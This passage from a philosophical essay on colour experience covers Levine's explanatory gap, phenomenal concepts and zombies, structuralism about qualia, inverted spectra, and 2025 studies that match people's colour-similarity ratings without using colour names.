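| Blue | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Purple | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The switches allow 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, of which only eight correspond to familiar hues. Unwin suggests that a more refined version might describe colours nobody has seen, perhaps including Levine's cool red. The present version can't describe a cool red, because turning red's second switch from warm to cool gives the settings for blue. Similarly, a warm green has the settings for yellow. Anyone who thinks a cool red would differ from blue must therefore think there is more to red than these three settings. Unwin could add a fourth switch, but Levine could then ask about whatever that one leaves out.

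In an unpublished draft also called *Why Do Colours Look The Way They Do?*, Unwin applies the idea to Mary. If someone tried to trick her with a turquoise banana, she could see at once that its colour was mixed, and she would know from her science that yellow isn't. She would not need to scan her brain, as Dennett's Mary might. This works only if she can tell a mixed hue from an unmixed one the first time she sees it. The banana in Dennett's story is blue, which is unmixed like yellow, so to detect that trick she would also have to be able to tell that the colour was cool.

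Unwin argues more generally that good explanations need not be reductions. To reduce chemistry to physics, scientists derive the laws of chemistry from those of physics together with *bridge principles*, such as that a carbon atom is one with six protons. Nobody asks why carbon has six protons and not seven, because an atom with seven would be nitrogen. For colour, the bridge principle would be "A person sees red if and only if …", completed with a physical description, but Levine wants that principle itself explained.

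Unwin therefore proposes that scientists give up on reduction and look for connections between experiences and the brain, and among experiences themselves. He points out that we have no reduction of brightness either, yet nobody wonders whether other people see a lamp growing dimmer when we see it growing brighter. Hue is puzzling because its structure is hard to notice. If we understood that structure well enough, the idea that cucumbers look red to other people might seem as far-fetched as the idea that the sun looks dim to them.

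Unwin (2009), in *Explaining Colour Phenomenology*, raises the objection that the easiest way to make people less puzzled is to make them less curious. He answers that any account of explanation has to take some notice of what people find puzzling. He also argues that a law can explain things without being necessary. The law of gravity might have been different, but it doesn't follow that the planets could just as easily have moved in other orbits. This is a good defence of explanation by laws, but scientists could not find a law for the look of red without people who knew that look, and Carnap's law for "sees yellow" has the same limitation.

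In *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap*, Farkas thinks Levine should have compared the feeling with the role the nerve cells play, not directly with the cells themselves. Pain is unpleasant, so it makes sense that people avoid it, and it seems to be in a part of the body, so it directs attention to the injury. The smell of petrol could not play this role, because smells don't seem to be located in a knee or a hand. If Mary had had every kind of experience but nobody had told her which brain process went with each, she could eventually work out that C-fibres go with pain.

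The argument is persuasive for pain but much less so for colour, as Farkas recognises. Red is not unpleasant in a way that would make people avoid tomatoes, and she relies on Hardin to show that red and green play different roles. She also admits that she hasn't explained why the processes come with any experience at all. On the theory she prefers, an experience has its role because of how it feels. The feeling then helps explain what people do, but the physical description still doesn't explain the feeling.

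### Two ways of thinking about one state

Many physicalists accept the explanatory gap and try to explain why it would exist even if physicalism were true. They build on the reply that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way, and they locate the gap between her two concepts of the same state, the phenomenal concept "this look" and the physical concept.

*Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers, 2006) describes several versions of this *phenomenal-concept strategy*. Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts with the ability to recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. Christopher Hill held that physical and phenomenal concepts belong to separate mental faculties and play different parts in reasoning. Others compare phenomenal concepts with the word "now", since someone could know the whole history of the universe without knowing what time it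 is. David Papineau suggested that a thought about an experience contains the experience itself, much as quotation marks contain a word. The thought has the form "That state: …", with the experience filling the blank.

All these proposals attribute some special feature to human thought. Chalmers uses "C" for the claim that people have this feature. For the strategy to work, C must be true, explain why we face the gap, and have a physical explanation itself. Physicalists would then have explained in physical terms why experience seems inexplicable, which might be the next best thing to explaining experience.

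Chalmers argues that C can't meet the last two conditions together. His argument uses *zombies*, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to us but have no experiences. Most of the physicalists he is addressing grant that zombies are conceivable, while denying that they are possible. That is all he needs:

1. Either we can conceive of zombies that lack the feature C describes, or we cannot.
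2. Suppose we can. Then the complete physical truth does not make it intelligible why we have the feature, and there is a new explanatory gap between physics and C.
3. Suppose we cannot. Then the zombies we conceive of have the feature too. But they do not share our situation, because we know what our experiences are like and they have no experiences to know about. The feature is therefore not enough to explain our situation.
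4. So either physics does not explain C, or C does not explain our situation.

The third step is the most controversial. Chalmers supports it with a zombie version of Mary. When Zombie Mary leaves her black-and-white room, she learns to sort red things together and can think "I am in this state now". But she has no experience of red, so unlike Mary, she doesn't learn what it is like to see red.

Papineau's version of the strategy shows how the dilemma works. Suppose an engineer builds a system whose thoughts contain one of its own neural states, N, in the form "That state: N". If the engineer replaced N with a different state that did the same job, we would not expect the system to know the difference. It could point to whatever state it was in, but would know nothing about what the state was like. If the thought instead contained the look of red, we would expect the thinker to know something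 about that look, and to know something different if the look of green replaced it. But this second case assumes the look of red from the start.

### How physicalists can answer

A physicalist can accept that physics does not explain C. Chalmers considers this the most reasonable answer, and it is consistent with physicalism. But it replaces one unexplained fact with another, so the strategy no longer gives a reason to believe such gaps are harmless.

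Another answer is that C explains only part of our situation, such as why nobody can derive "this look" from a description of nerve cells. Zombies would have the same difficulty, so this part could have a physical explanation. Chalmers objects that the argument against physicalism starts from our *knowledge* of experience, which zombies lack. His objection is fair if the aim is to defend physicalism. But the more modest claim is still useful for the question of replacement, because it would explain why people who learn all the numbers still need a separate concept for the look, even if the numbers leave no fact out.

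Physicalists can also deny that zombies are worse off than we are. Katalin Balog argues that a zombie who says "I am conscious" is using "conscious" to refer to one of its brain states, and so says something true. Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in any sense beyond how they function, and thinks the one who says no would be right. He also considers the suggestion that Mary, like Zombie Mary, learns only "I am in this state now". Mary seems to learn more than that, because someone else who knew all the physical facts would know which state she was in but might still not know what it was like for her.

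The strength of this dilemma depends on how far we trust our judgements about zombies. A physicalist thinks that zombies are impossible and that we can conceive of them only because of the peculiar way we think about experience. On that view, our confident judgements about what zombies would know may be no more reliable than our impression that they could exist. Chalmers would answer that the physicalists he is criticising accept that we know more than zombies would. Some physicalists don't accept this, so the dilemma threatens their position less.

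Finally, a physicalist can reject the assumption that explaining a fact must make its opposite inconceivable. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that even facts about water don't follow from microphysics by reasoning alone, although scientists have explained them. Chalmers and Jackson dispute this. If Block and Stalnaker are right, the original gap between R and the look of red may disappear in the same way, and physicalists won't need a theory of phenomenal concepts to deal with it.

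### Does the gap need an explanation?

Some physicalists think Levine's question is a mistake. If R *is* the look of red, asking why they go together is like asking why carbon has six protons. We explain why two different things occur together, but not why a thing is itself. Scientists would accept the identity, as Feigl did, because it is simpler than believing in two things that always occur together.

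Levine came to distinguish ordinary identities from "gappy" ones. *Joe Levine's Purple Haze*, Chalmers's slides on Levine's 2001 book, explains the difference. Once people accept that water is H₂O, they can no longer coherently imagine all the H₂O in the world without any water. If they accept that an experience is a brain state, they may have to say that the state never occurs without the experience, but asking why still seems to make sense. Chalmers notes that Levine uses the gap to define the sense in which zombies are conceivable and water without H₂O is not. If so, Levine can't offer the conceivability of zombies as independent evidence for the gap.

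In 1983 Levine thought that a physicalist's only way out was to deny or dissolve the intuition behind his argument. *Illusionism* takes this approach, holding that experiences do not have the special qualities they seem to have. Dennett, in *Qualia Disqualified*, compares the topic of qualia to a badly tangled kite string, which is easier to replace than to unravel. For an illusionist, science has to explain why people believe that their experiences have such qualities and why they find them so mysterious, but not why R has the look of red as philosophers conceive of it. Chalmers notes a milder form of this approach, which accepts that people are conscious and tries to explain only why they wrongly think there is a gap.

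Illusionism has a major advantage because a description of the brain might explain beliefs and reports, including what Levine wrote about R and G. The main objection goes back to Kripke's point about pain. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but seeming to be in pain already appears to be an experience with a painful quality. An illusionist can reply that the person only judges that there is such a quality. This reply is consistent, but many people find it harder to believe than the claim that science has left something unexplained.

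Levine later moved in the opposite direction. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Quality and Content*, a review of his later papers, he came to think that our acquaintance with our own experiences might be a brute relation that no physical mechanism explains. If it is, he wrote, "materialism is false". He also said that he had come closer to Chalmers, but Chalmers thinks the gap proves that consciousness is not physical, whereas Levine thinks that consciousness not being physical best explains why the gap persists. Levine's argument therefore has to be weighed against other explanations, and it is weaker than it looks as long as dualists can't state the laws that would replace a physical explanation.

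### More than a correlation

Suppose neuroscientists discover a formula that takes recordings from a person's visual cortex and always gives the hue the person reports. The formula would be very useful, but it would give the same results if the brain process that goes with red had always gone with the look of green and people had learned to call that look "red".

To explain the look of red, a quantitative description would have to work like the molecular explanation of boiling. Anyone who understood it would see why this brain activity looks red and could no longer conceive of the same activity looking green. They wouldn't need to rely on a law that already pairs the activity with red. The description would also show which features of the activity make it look red. Scientists could then examine the aliens' valves and determine whether the aliens see red, which they can't do with a formula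 based on human reports.

Colour science comes closest to this standard when it explains relations between looks, such as why two lights match. Nobody has an explanation of this kind for the look of red itself. We would not need one if we could show that the look of red consists entirely in its relations to other colours.

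## Red defined by its place among the colours, and the inverted spectrum

Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, pink lies between red and white, and green looks very unlike red. *Structuralists* about qualia think that such facts are all there is to how red looks. If they are right, a complete map of similarities, with numerals instead of colour names, would leave out nothing about how colours look. Levine's question would then become a question about the relations among brain processes.

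Definitions of this kind seem circular. Austen Clark suggested that "orange" could at best mean something like "a reddish yellow, equally similar to red as to yellow", but "red" and "yellow" would then need definitions that mention orange. Carnap had found a way to avoid this in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928). He imagined a railway map without names. If only one station has eight lines running into it, a traveller can work out which station that is, and then identify its neighbours by their connections to it. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, notes that for much of the book Carnap described experiences in the same way, using only their similarities to one another.

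### Identifying red and saying what it is

*Neurophenomenal structuralism* (Lyre, 2022) gives a smaller example, in which three points are 3, 4 and 5 metres apart. These distances distinguish the points, since only one point is 3 metres from one neighbour and 4 metres from the other. If all three distances were 4 metres, they would not distinguish the points.

Someone can single out a point by its distances and still not know whether a tree or a lamp post is there. We can therefore distinguish two claims about colours. *Weak structuralism* is the claim that red's relations to the other looks are enough to identify it, because no other look has the same relations. *Strong structuralism* is the claim that those relations are all there is to the look of red.

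Lyre defends strong structuralism. He holds that an experience is "fully individuated by its place" in the structure of all the colour experiences a person can have, and that brain activity mirrors this structure. One of his reasons is that if purple, blue and green were self-contained qualities, it would be hard to explain why purple looks more like blue than like green. But a 3-kilogram stone is closer in mass to a 4-kilogram stone than to a 9-kilogram one because each stone has a mass of its own. Lyre admits he has no proof, but argues that structuralism fits better with what we know about perception. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has just been in cold water and cool to one that has just been in hot water. This is good evidence that the nervous system works by comparison, but a feeling that results from a comparison may still have a quality of its own.

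If red is what it is because of its relations to other colours, as strong structuralism claims, a large change in one part of the structure changes every other colour too. People who can't tell red from green should therefore experience all colours differently from other people, including yellow and blue. Lyre accepts this surprising consequence. But some of the few people who are colour-blind in only one eye have reported that certain yellows and blues look the same through either eye. This seems to count against Lyre, though he could reply that such a person has a single colour space to which both eyes contribute.

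Lyre locates the structure in the relations between the looks of colours, whereas Loorits (2019), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains*, locates it within each look. Drawing on the neuroscientists Francis Crick and Christof Koch, he proposes that a quale is a vast network of unconscious associations that exists in the brain as a pattern of activity. He predicts that a device that could stimulate the brain precisely enough would let people break the look of red into its parts and perceive its structure.

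This resembles Churchland's comparison of a colour sensation with a chord, and raises a similar difficulty. A musician who picks out the notes in a chord still hears the sound of each one. If people analysed red and found elements with their own look or feel, they would have discovered more qualities rather than a structure without any. Loorits would then have to show that people could analyse those elements too, until no quality remained.

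### Marigolds and violets

John Locke described the standard test case in 1689. Suppose violets look to one man the way marigolds look to everyone else, and vice versa. He has learned to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", and he sorts flowers as well as anyone. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference.

Philosophers call this an *inverted spectrum*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* points out that the name is misleading, because only the experiences change places, not the wavelengths or the colours of the flowers. If such a case is possible, and the man's colours stand in all the same relations to one another as everyone else's, strong structuralism is false, because the same structure can go with different looks.

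Logical positivists such as Schlick dismissed the case as meaningless, because no observation could confirm it. Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block developed a reply that starts from a single person, whom Ludwig Wittgenstein had imagined:

1. A man wakes up to find that red things look blue to him and blue things look red. He remarks on how cold the glowing coals look and how warm the clear sky looks. We understand what he is telling us.
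2. He gets used to calling the coals "red" and the sky "blue" again, but remembers that they used to look different.
3. He loses this memory, and nothing in his behaviour gives him away any more.
4. If he can end up in this condition, someone else could be in it from birth.

Dennett doubts that the man's experiences would stay inverted throughout. Once he has forgotten the change, nothing seems wrong to him, so perhaps the old looks have returned. The third step also assumes that the exchanged looks have all the relations that the original ones had, since otherwise the man would not behave like everyone else. Coals that look cold to him suggest that some relations have changed. Whether any rearrangement of a given colour space keeps all the relations is a mathematical question.

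### Four colours on a square

Let d(x, y) be how different the colours x and y look. Suppose that whatever looks x to most people looks f(x) to the inverted person. If all the colours x are among the looks that f rearranges, judgements of similarity can't reveal the inversion as long as, for every pair of colours,

d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y).

Mathematicians call a rearrangement with this property a *symmetry*. Leaving every colour in place is always a symmetry, called the *identity*, so an undetectable inversion requires another symmetry besides it.

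Suppose a creature sees only red, yellow, green and blue, and we place these colours in that order around the corners of a square. Neighbouring colours differ by 1, and opposite colours (red and green, yellow and blue) differ by 1.5. These numbers are judged differences, so they don't have to match the geometry of a flat square, whose diagonals would be about 1.41. The four colours can be arranged on the corners in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. To keep the distances the same, red can go to any of the four corners, but green must go to the opposite one. Yellow can go to either remaining corner, and blue takes the last. So 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 arrangements keep the distances, and these are the symmetries of the square.

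Now suppose that red and yellow look a little more alike, differing by only 0.8. No other pair differs by 0.8, so red and yellow must either stay where they are or swap places. If they swap, green and blue must swap too. Only two symmetries remain. Finally, let yellow and green differ by 0.9. The double swap no longer works, because things that look yellow and green to most people would look red and blue to the inverted person, and red and blue differ by 1.

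| Red, yellow, green and blue become | All sides 1 | Red–yellow 0.8 | Yellow–green also 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, yellow, green, blue (identity) | yes | yes | yes |
| yellow, green, blue, red | yes | no | no |
| green, blue, red, yellow | yes | no | no |
| blue, red, yellow, green | yes | no | no |
| green, yellow, red, blue (red and green exchanged) | yes | no | no |
| red, blue, green, yellow (Locke's exchange) | yes | no | no |
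| yellow, red, blue, green | yes | yes | no |
| blue, green, yellow, red | yes | no | no |

Weak structuralism is therefore false of the perfect square and true of the uneven one. Nida-Rümelin's Marianna has seen four coloured slides but has not learned which is which. She could work this out from the list of uneven distances and a look at the slides, without colour words or instruments. The two slides that look most alike are red and yellow. The one that also looks fairly close to a third slide is yellow, and the other is red. The third slide is green, and the remaining one is blue.

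An inversion also has to leave intact whatever else people do with colours in their minds, as the forum post *inverting qualia with group theory* emphasises. Suppose someone sees a colour x and imagines its opposite, o(x). The inversion stays hidden only if

f(o(x)) = o(f(x)).

Exchanging red and green passes this test, but exchanging only red and yellow fails it. Green, the opposite of red, would stay the same and so be paired with yellow, whose opposite is blue.

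### The shape of human colour space

Human colour space is uneven in many ways, and Clark, Hardin and the psychologist Stephen Palmer have all used this against Locke's assumption that nobody could detect an inversion. For example, the most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark. On a standard computer screen, the purest yellow has a CIELAB lightness of 97 and the purest blue has 32. If yellow and blue changed places but lightness stayed the same, a vivid dark blue would have to look like an equally vivid dark yellow, but dark yellows are dull browns. The inverted person would say that the most vivid "blues" are lighter than the most vivid "yellows", and everyone else would disagree.

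Palmer identified three inversions that avoid this problem. In terms of CIELAB's coordinates, they are roughly:

- reversing red and green (a\* becomes −a\*);
- reversing yellow and blue together with light and dark (b\* becomes −b\* and L\* becomes 100 − L\*);
- reversing all three.

Proposed inversions of the spectrum run into asymmetries among the colours. Munsell's circle has five main hues at equal intervals: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Red is two steps from blue, with purple in between, but green is only one step from blue. If red and green changed places, the many purples between red and blue would have to fit into the smaller range of blue-greens, and the inverted person would be unable to tell some purple things apart. Colours also differ in how they change when darkened or lightened. Dark yellow looks brown and pale red looks pink, but dark blue still looks blue and pale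 green still looks green. Red also looks warm, while blue looks cool.

Some of these differences may come from language or habit. Block suggests that people could easily have had a separate name for light green, and we may associate red with warmth because of fire. The spacing of the hues is harder to explain this way, since it concerns which colours people can tell apart. It gives good reason to think that any exact inversion of human colours could be detected by at least one test.

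An approximate inversion could go unnoticed. On the uneven square, a person with red and green exchanged would judge red and yellow to differ by 0.9 instead of 0.8, and yellow and green by 0.8 instead of 0.9. The other four distances would be normal. If ordinary people's judgements varied by 0.2, nobody would notice the difference. Real people do vary, as their disagreements about unique green show. So the asymmetries make an inversion detectable in principle, but the tests must be more precise than the normal differences between people.

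### Other creatures and other looks

Shoemaker and Block don't think the argument against structuralism depends on human colour space. Shoemaker considered creatures that see only black, white and grey. If each grey of lightness L looked to them the way a grey of lightness 100 − L looks to us, every difference in lightness would stay the same. Block imagined people much like us whose colour space was symmetrical. Strong structuralism is a claim about what looks are, so it should hold for these creatures too, and inverting their colours would leave every relation between the colours intact.

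Lyre replies that colour is connected with the other senses. Dark objects get hotter in the sun than light ones, and he thinks an inversion would conflict with such links. They would be a problem for Wittgenstein's man on the first morning. But a creature with inverted greys from birth would learn that the objects it calls "dark" get hot, whatever they look like to it, so it would have the same expectations as everyone else. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon make the bolder claim that every possible space of qualities must be asymmetrical. The perfect square looks like a consistent description of four colours, so they would have to show why nothing could experience those colours.

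A strong structuralist could also insist that in a symmetrical space there is no fact about which look is which. Similarly, −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and swapping them everywhere leaves all the laws of algebra true. They are different numbers, but no law of algebra determines which one is i. On this view, a creature with the perfect square has four different looks, but it makes no sense to ask whether the look it gets from tomatoes is our red or our green. The view is consistent, but it helps only someone who already doubts that looks have a nature apart from their relations.

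Even for humans, asymmetry rules out inversions, which rearrange the looks people already have, but not the replacement of those looks with new ones. Suppose another creature had four looks that no human has ever experienced, which differed from one another by exactly the same amounts as the colours on the uneven square. No test of similarity could distinguish this creature from one that saw red, yellow, green and blue. Chalmers suggests that a field of sounds might even have the same structure as a field of colours. Asymmetry therefore supports weak structuralism but does not prove strong structuralism.

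Lyre accepts that he can't rule out the bare possibility of such a replacement. He still denies that two sets of looks with the same structure could differ, for two reasons. He thinks this view fits better with science, and that calling the look of red primitive explains nothing. The second point is fair, but something can exist even if nobody can explain it.

Chalmers shows that what the numbers describe depends on how the axes are labelled. He represents each colour experience by three coordinates between −1 and 1. If the first axis measures redness, the second blueness and the third brightness, then (1, 0, 1) is a bright pure red. If the first measures blueness and the second redness, the same coordinates describe a bright pure blue. Labelling the axes "redness" and "blueness" removes the ambiguity but brings back the qualitative words. The label "colour axes" leaves open which colour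 the coordinates describe, and "axes of experience" leaves open whether they describe a colour at all.

A structuralist can answer part of this by adding more structure, such as the fact that the red and blue axes have different numbers of distinguishable steps. Chalmers argues that similar problems will always arise, because Mary could know all the structure and still not know how red looks. Jackson, in his later work, would deny this, so Mary's case can't settle the dispute.

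### Men with exchanged cone pigments

In *Pseudonormal Vision* (1996), Nida-Rümelin argued that people with inverted spectra may exist. She relied on a theory that one form of red-green blindness occurs when the L cones contain the pigment that belongs in the M cones, and another when the M cones contain the L cones' pigment. If the theory is right, a few men should inherit both conditions and have the two pigments swapped. A 1974 estimate put the number at about 14 men in 10,000.

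These men would have all three pigments and could tell tomatoes from leaves. But if each cone kept its normal connections to the brain, a tomato would produce the signal that a leaf produces in other people. Vision scientists inferred that the men would have normal colour vision except that their sensations of red and green would be reversed, a reversal that would be "difficult, if not impossible, to prove". Nida-Rümelin argued that a philosophical theory has a problem if it implies that a hypothesis vision scientists take seriously is incoherent or false. Her argument does not require the prediction to be correct.

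The biology now looks doubtful, because L and M cones seem to be the same kind of cell apart from their pigment. If so, any cone with the L pigment is an L cone, and no pigment can be in the wrong cone.

Even if the biology had been right, the conclusion about how colours look would have needed a further step. Ross (1999), in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, points out that Nida-Rümelin's argument depends on vision scientists describing these men as inverted. The genetic evidence concerned pigments and cells. To infer reversed sensations from it, the scientists had to assume that how a tomato looks depends on which cells respond to it. A strong structuralist would say that it depends on how that response relates to other responses. Scientists should have a say about how pigments and nerves work, but it isn't clear that their description of the sensations settles a dispute about what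 sensations are.

The asymmetries of colour space could have provided some evidence. If red and green were reversed in these men, their judgements of similarity should have been slightly unusual, like the exchanged 0.8 and 0.9 on the square. Normal judgements would have been harder to interpret, because the looks might not have been reversed, or the asymmetries might come from the pigments and not from the parts of the brain that receive their signals.

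### Can one quality change on its own?

Riss (2026), in *Reframing Qualia*, argues that the look of red isn't a separate thing that could be moved from tomatoes to leaves, as inversion stories assume. In his view, a person's experience at any moment is a *phenomenal field*, in which features stand out from their surroundings and recede again. An apple's skin, for example, has a reddish sheen that shifts with the light, and this sheen matters to a hungry person because it helps them tell a good apple from a rotten one. When we speak of "the look of red", we pick one fairly stable difference out of this field and ignore both how it varies and what it does for the person.

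Riss compares this with two teachers who count the students at a school. One uses the enrolment list and the other counts who comes to class. Both numbers are correct for their purpose, but they can't be combined into a single true number of students. He thinks that "what red is like" and "what red does" are likewise two partial descriptions of one field, and that the explanatory gap appears when philosophers take them to describe two separate things.

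Riss poses a dilemma against inversion and similar stories. If a change in how things look affects how a person finds their way around, the person's mental organisation has also changed, and someone could detect it. If the change makes no such difference, it is not in itself a change in the experience.

Riss is right that nobody could change the look of tomatoes and leave everything else as it was, since tomatoes would then no longer resemble strawberries. But Locke's inversion changes all the looks together and is supposed to preserve their relations. To answer it, Riss needs the second half of his dilemma, which comes close to assuming that looks consist in what they do for a person. He weakens that half by granting that what a look does for someone doesn't completely determine its form, and that colours can shift in appearance as the eye adapts while the person can still tell them apart.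 If such a shift is possible, it is hard to see why it must always be too small to count as a change in how something looks.

Riss also cites Neil Campbell, who argued in 2000 that emotions are part of how colours look. If red is exciting in itself, a person to whom leaves looked red would find forests exciting, and this might show in their behaviour. Like the other asymmetries, this would help us to detect an inversion. A map of similarities between colours would also be incomplete unless it included emotions.

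### What the relations relate

Relations seem to need something to relate. Three points can't be 3, 4 and 5 metres apart unless there are three points, and it may seem that red and orange can't be similar unless each already has a quality of its own.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that we learn only the structure of the physical world from science. Newman replied that this is hardly any information if any relation is allowed. We could take four coins from a pocket, declare two of them "0.8 apart" and two others "0.9 apart", and continue until they have all the distances on the uneven square. Any four things have that structure under some relation, so a structural description has content only if it specifies which relation it is about. Lyre agrees, and argues that relations in space and time can pass from the world into the brain.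 For example, two touches at different places on the arm activate different nerve fibres, one after the other.

For colours, the relation has to be something like "looks more alike than". This expression is qualitative, so a map of colours still depends on qualitative language even after numerals have replaced all the colour names. Clark instead uses the ability to tell things apart, which an experimenter can measure. But a camera with the right software can distinguish the colours that we can, and presumably nothing looks any way to a camera. Lyre responds that a colour experience also requires whatever mechanism makes brain states conscious in general. He doesn't say what that mechanism is, because his theory is meant to explain only why an experience has one quality and not another.

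The structure of brain activity is ambiguous in a similar way. Hues form a ring, but so do the angles of a line, because a line returns to its starting position after half a turn. A ring-shaped pattern of activity might therefore represent either. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that what such a pattern represents depends on how the rest of the brain uses it. On this view, the relevant structure is much larger than a colour space, because it has to include what people do with colours.

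None of this shows that the things related must have a qualitative nature of their own. Being Tuesday is nothing more than being the day between Monday and Wednesday. Every actual Tuesday also has its own weather, but the weather doesn't make it Tuesday. Lyre can likewise say that the brain state occupying red's place in the structure has plenty of physical features, but only its relations make it an experience of red. The objection therefore doesn't refute strong structuralism. An opponent can answer that the look of red is more like the weather than like the name of the day. Russellian monists go further and hold that whatever occupies red's place has a hidden nature that makes up the look.

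If strong structuralism is true, a description of how colours look needs very few qualitative words, perhaps only "look more alike than". Mary already understands that expression, because she has seen greys and can compare them. So if her map covered all the relations that matter, she could know how red looks before she left her room.

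## Comparing people's colour experiences without using colour names

On the uneven square, the distances alone were enough to identify the red corner. If human colour space is uneven enough, the same should be possible with real people. Two groups could rate how similar various colours look. Someone could then match the colours in one group's ratings to those in the other's using only the ratings, without any colour names.

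In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) compared people's experiences of 93 colours without using colour names. They call the relations among a person's colour experiences a "qualia structure". Earlier comparisons of similarity ratings usually assumed that a red patch gives everyone corresponding experiences, which rules out Locke's inverted spectrum from the start. Kawakita and colleagues instead allowed any colour in one group's ratings to correspond to any colour in the other group's.

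### The ratings

Participants did the experiment online, on their own screens. Two coloured circles appeared for a quarter of a second, and the participant rated how different they looked, from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most different). The researchers recruited 488 people from the general population as the colour-typical group and kept the data of 426, excluding those who failed attention checks or whose ratings changed too much when they judged the same pairs again. Another 548 people said they were colour-blind, and 257 remained after the same checks and an online test with numbers hidden among coloured dots. Most of these 257 probably had some form of red-green colour-blindness.

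If each colour is also paired with itself, 93 colours make 4,371 pairs. No participant judged more than 162 of these, which is too few for a personal map, so the researchers pooled the ratings. They drew two separate groups of 128 people at random and took 75 ratings from each person, which gave 9,600 ratings per group. A computer made a map of the 93 colours from each group's ratings and calculated a table of the distances between the colours on it. The researchers repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups.

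### Matching two tables

They compared the tables using *Gromov–Wasserstein alignment*. A made-up example with three colours shows how it works. In the first group's table, red and orange are 2 apart, orange and green 5, and red and green 7. In the second group's table, where the colours are labelled only with letters, A and B are 7 apart, A and C 5, and B and C 3.

1. Choose a trial matching, such as red with A, orange with B and green with C.
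2. Compare each distance in the first table with the corresponding one in the second. Red and orange are 2 apart but A and B are 7 apart, so they disagree by 5.
3. Square the disagreements and add them up, which gives 25 + 4 + 4 = 33. This is the mismatch.
4. Look for the matching with the smallest mismatch.

| Red | Orange | Green | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 33 |
| A | C | B | 13 |
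| B | A | C | 41 |
| B | C | A | 1 |
| C | A | B | 29 |
| C | B | A | 9 |

The best matching links red to B, orange to C and green to A. The researchers look up which colours the letters stood for only after the matching is done. The *matching rate* is the percentage of colours that the method has linked to themselves. If B is red, C is orange and A is green, the rate is 100 per cent.

With 93 colours there are more than 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings, far too many to try. The researchers therefore let the computer divide each colour among several partners and adjust the shares gradually. If D and D′ are the two tables and Γᵢₖ is the share of colour i that goes to colour k in the other table, the computer minimises

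Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Each term compares a distance in one table with a distance in the other, and counts only to the extent that the matching pairs i with k and j with l. Gradual adjustment can end at a matching that no small change improves, even though a very different one would be better. The researchers therefore ran 200 searches from random starting points and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. They did not use the matching rate to choose it, since that would have required the labels.

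A colour counts as correctly matched if its largest share goes to the same colour in the other table. The researchers also counted how often the right colour had one of the three or five largest shares. These are the averages over the 20 pairs of groups:

| Groups compared | Largest share | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-typical with colour-typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
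| Colour-typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The first row is good evidence for weak structuralism, the claim that a colour's relations to other colours are enough to identify it. If one group's table had names and the other's had only numbers, a computer could name about half of the numbered colours exactly and come close for nearly all the rest.

### A high correlation and a failed match

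A simpler way to compare two tables is to calculate their correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one example, the correlation was 0.88 between two colour-typical groups and 0.66 between a colour-typical and a colour-blind group. The matching rate for the second pair was no better than chance, even though a correlation of 0.66 looks like substantial agreement.

This can happen because the pairing of colours is fixed before the correlation is calculated. The correlation measures whether colours that are far apart in one table are also far apart in the other, but not whether a different pairing would fit just as well. Suppose two people both rate two reds as 1 apart, two blues as 1 apart, and every red as 7 from every blue. Their tables are identical, so the correlation is perfect. But we can swap the two reds with each other, or swap the reds with the blues, without changing any distance.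 Of the 24 possible matchings, eight preserve every distance, and in five of those every colour is matched to the wrong one.

Real tables are less symmetrical, but a small difference can still make a wrong matching fit best, depending on where it occurs. In simulations, Kawakita and colleagues kept the correlation at about 0.7 and found that matching rates ranged from nearly perfect to chance. They think the colour-blind groups failed to match the others because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind participants' space but far apart in everyone else's.

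A matching rate of 3.8 per cent doesn't show that the two groups' colours have almost nothing in common, because one local difference can change which overall matching fits best and so give blues and yellows the wrong partners too. The two groups also did slightly different versions of the task. For example, the colour-blind participants used a scale from −4 to 4 with no zero. These differences probably don't explain the failure, but identical tasks would have ruled out that possibility.

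### What the averages hide

Pooling the data also means that a table may not describe any one person. Suppose one person in a hundred had red and green exchanged. Each group of 128 would contain about one such person, whose 75 ratings would be pooled with about 9,500 others and hardly change the table, so the groups would still match. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person, or roughly eight hours at the pace of their experiment. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the two senior researchers, acknowledged in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that "we could not say anything about individual differences". A 2026 preprint by Togashi, Oizumi and others addresses how to match individuals.

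Other evidence suggests that individuals do differ. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception* (2025), Zimnicki and Rogers found that each person's own map predicted their judgements better than other people's maps or CIELAB did. The maps fell into two clusters, one where the colours formed more distinct categories and one where they shaded into each other more smoothly. Pooled ratings would blend the two clusters. But Zimnicki and Rogers compared the maps colour by colour, so their result doesn't show whether maps from different clusters would match without labels.

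Age might also make a difference. *Do you see what I see?* (Kyoto University, 2025) describes a 2025 study in which Yusuke Moriguchi, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues tested children aged 3 to 12 in Japan, children aged 6 to 8 in China, and Japanese adults. Participants used a touch screen to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from nine colours on a four-level scale, so they didn't need colour words. About half of the three-year-olds finished the task and gave reliable answers. The overall structure of the ratings was much the same at all ages and in both countries, but the ratings of some pairs seemed to change with age.

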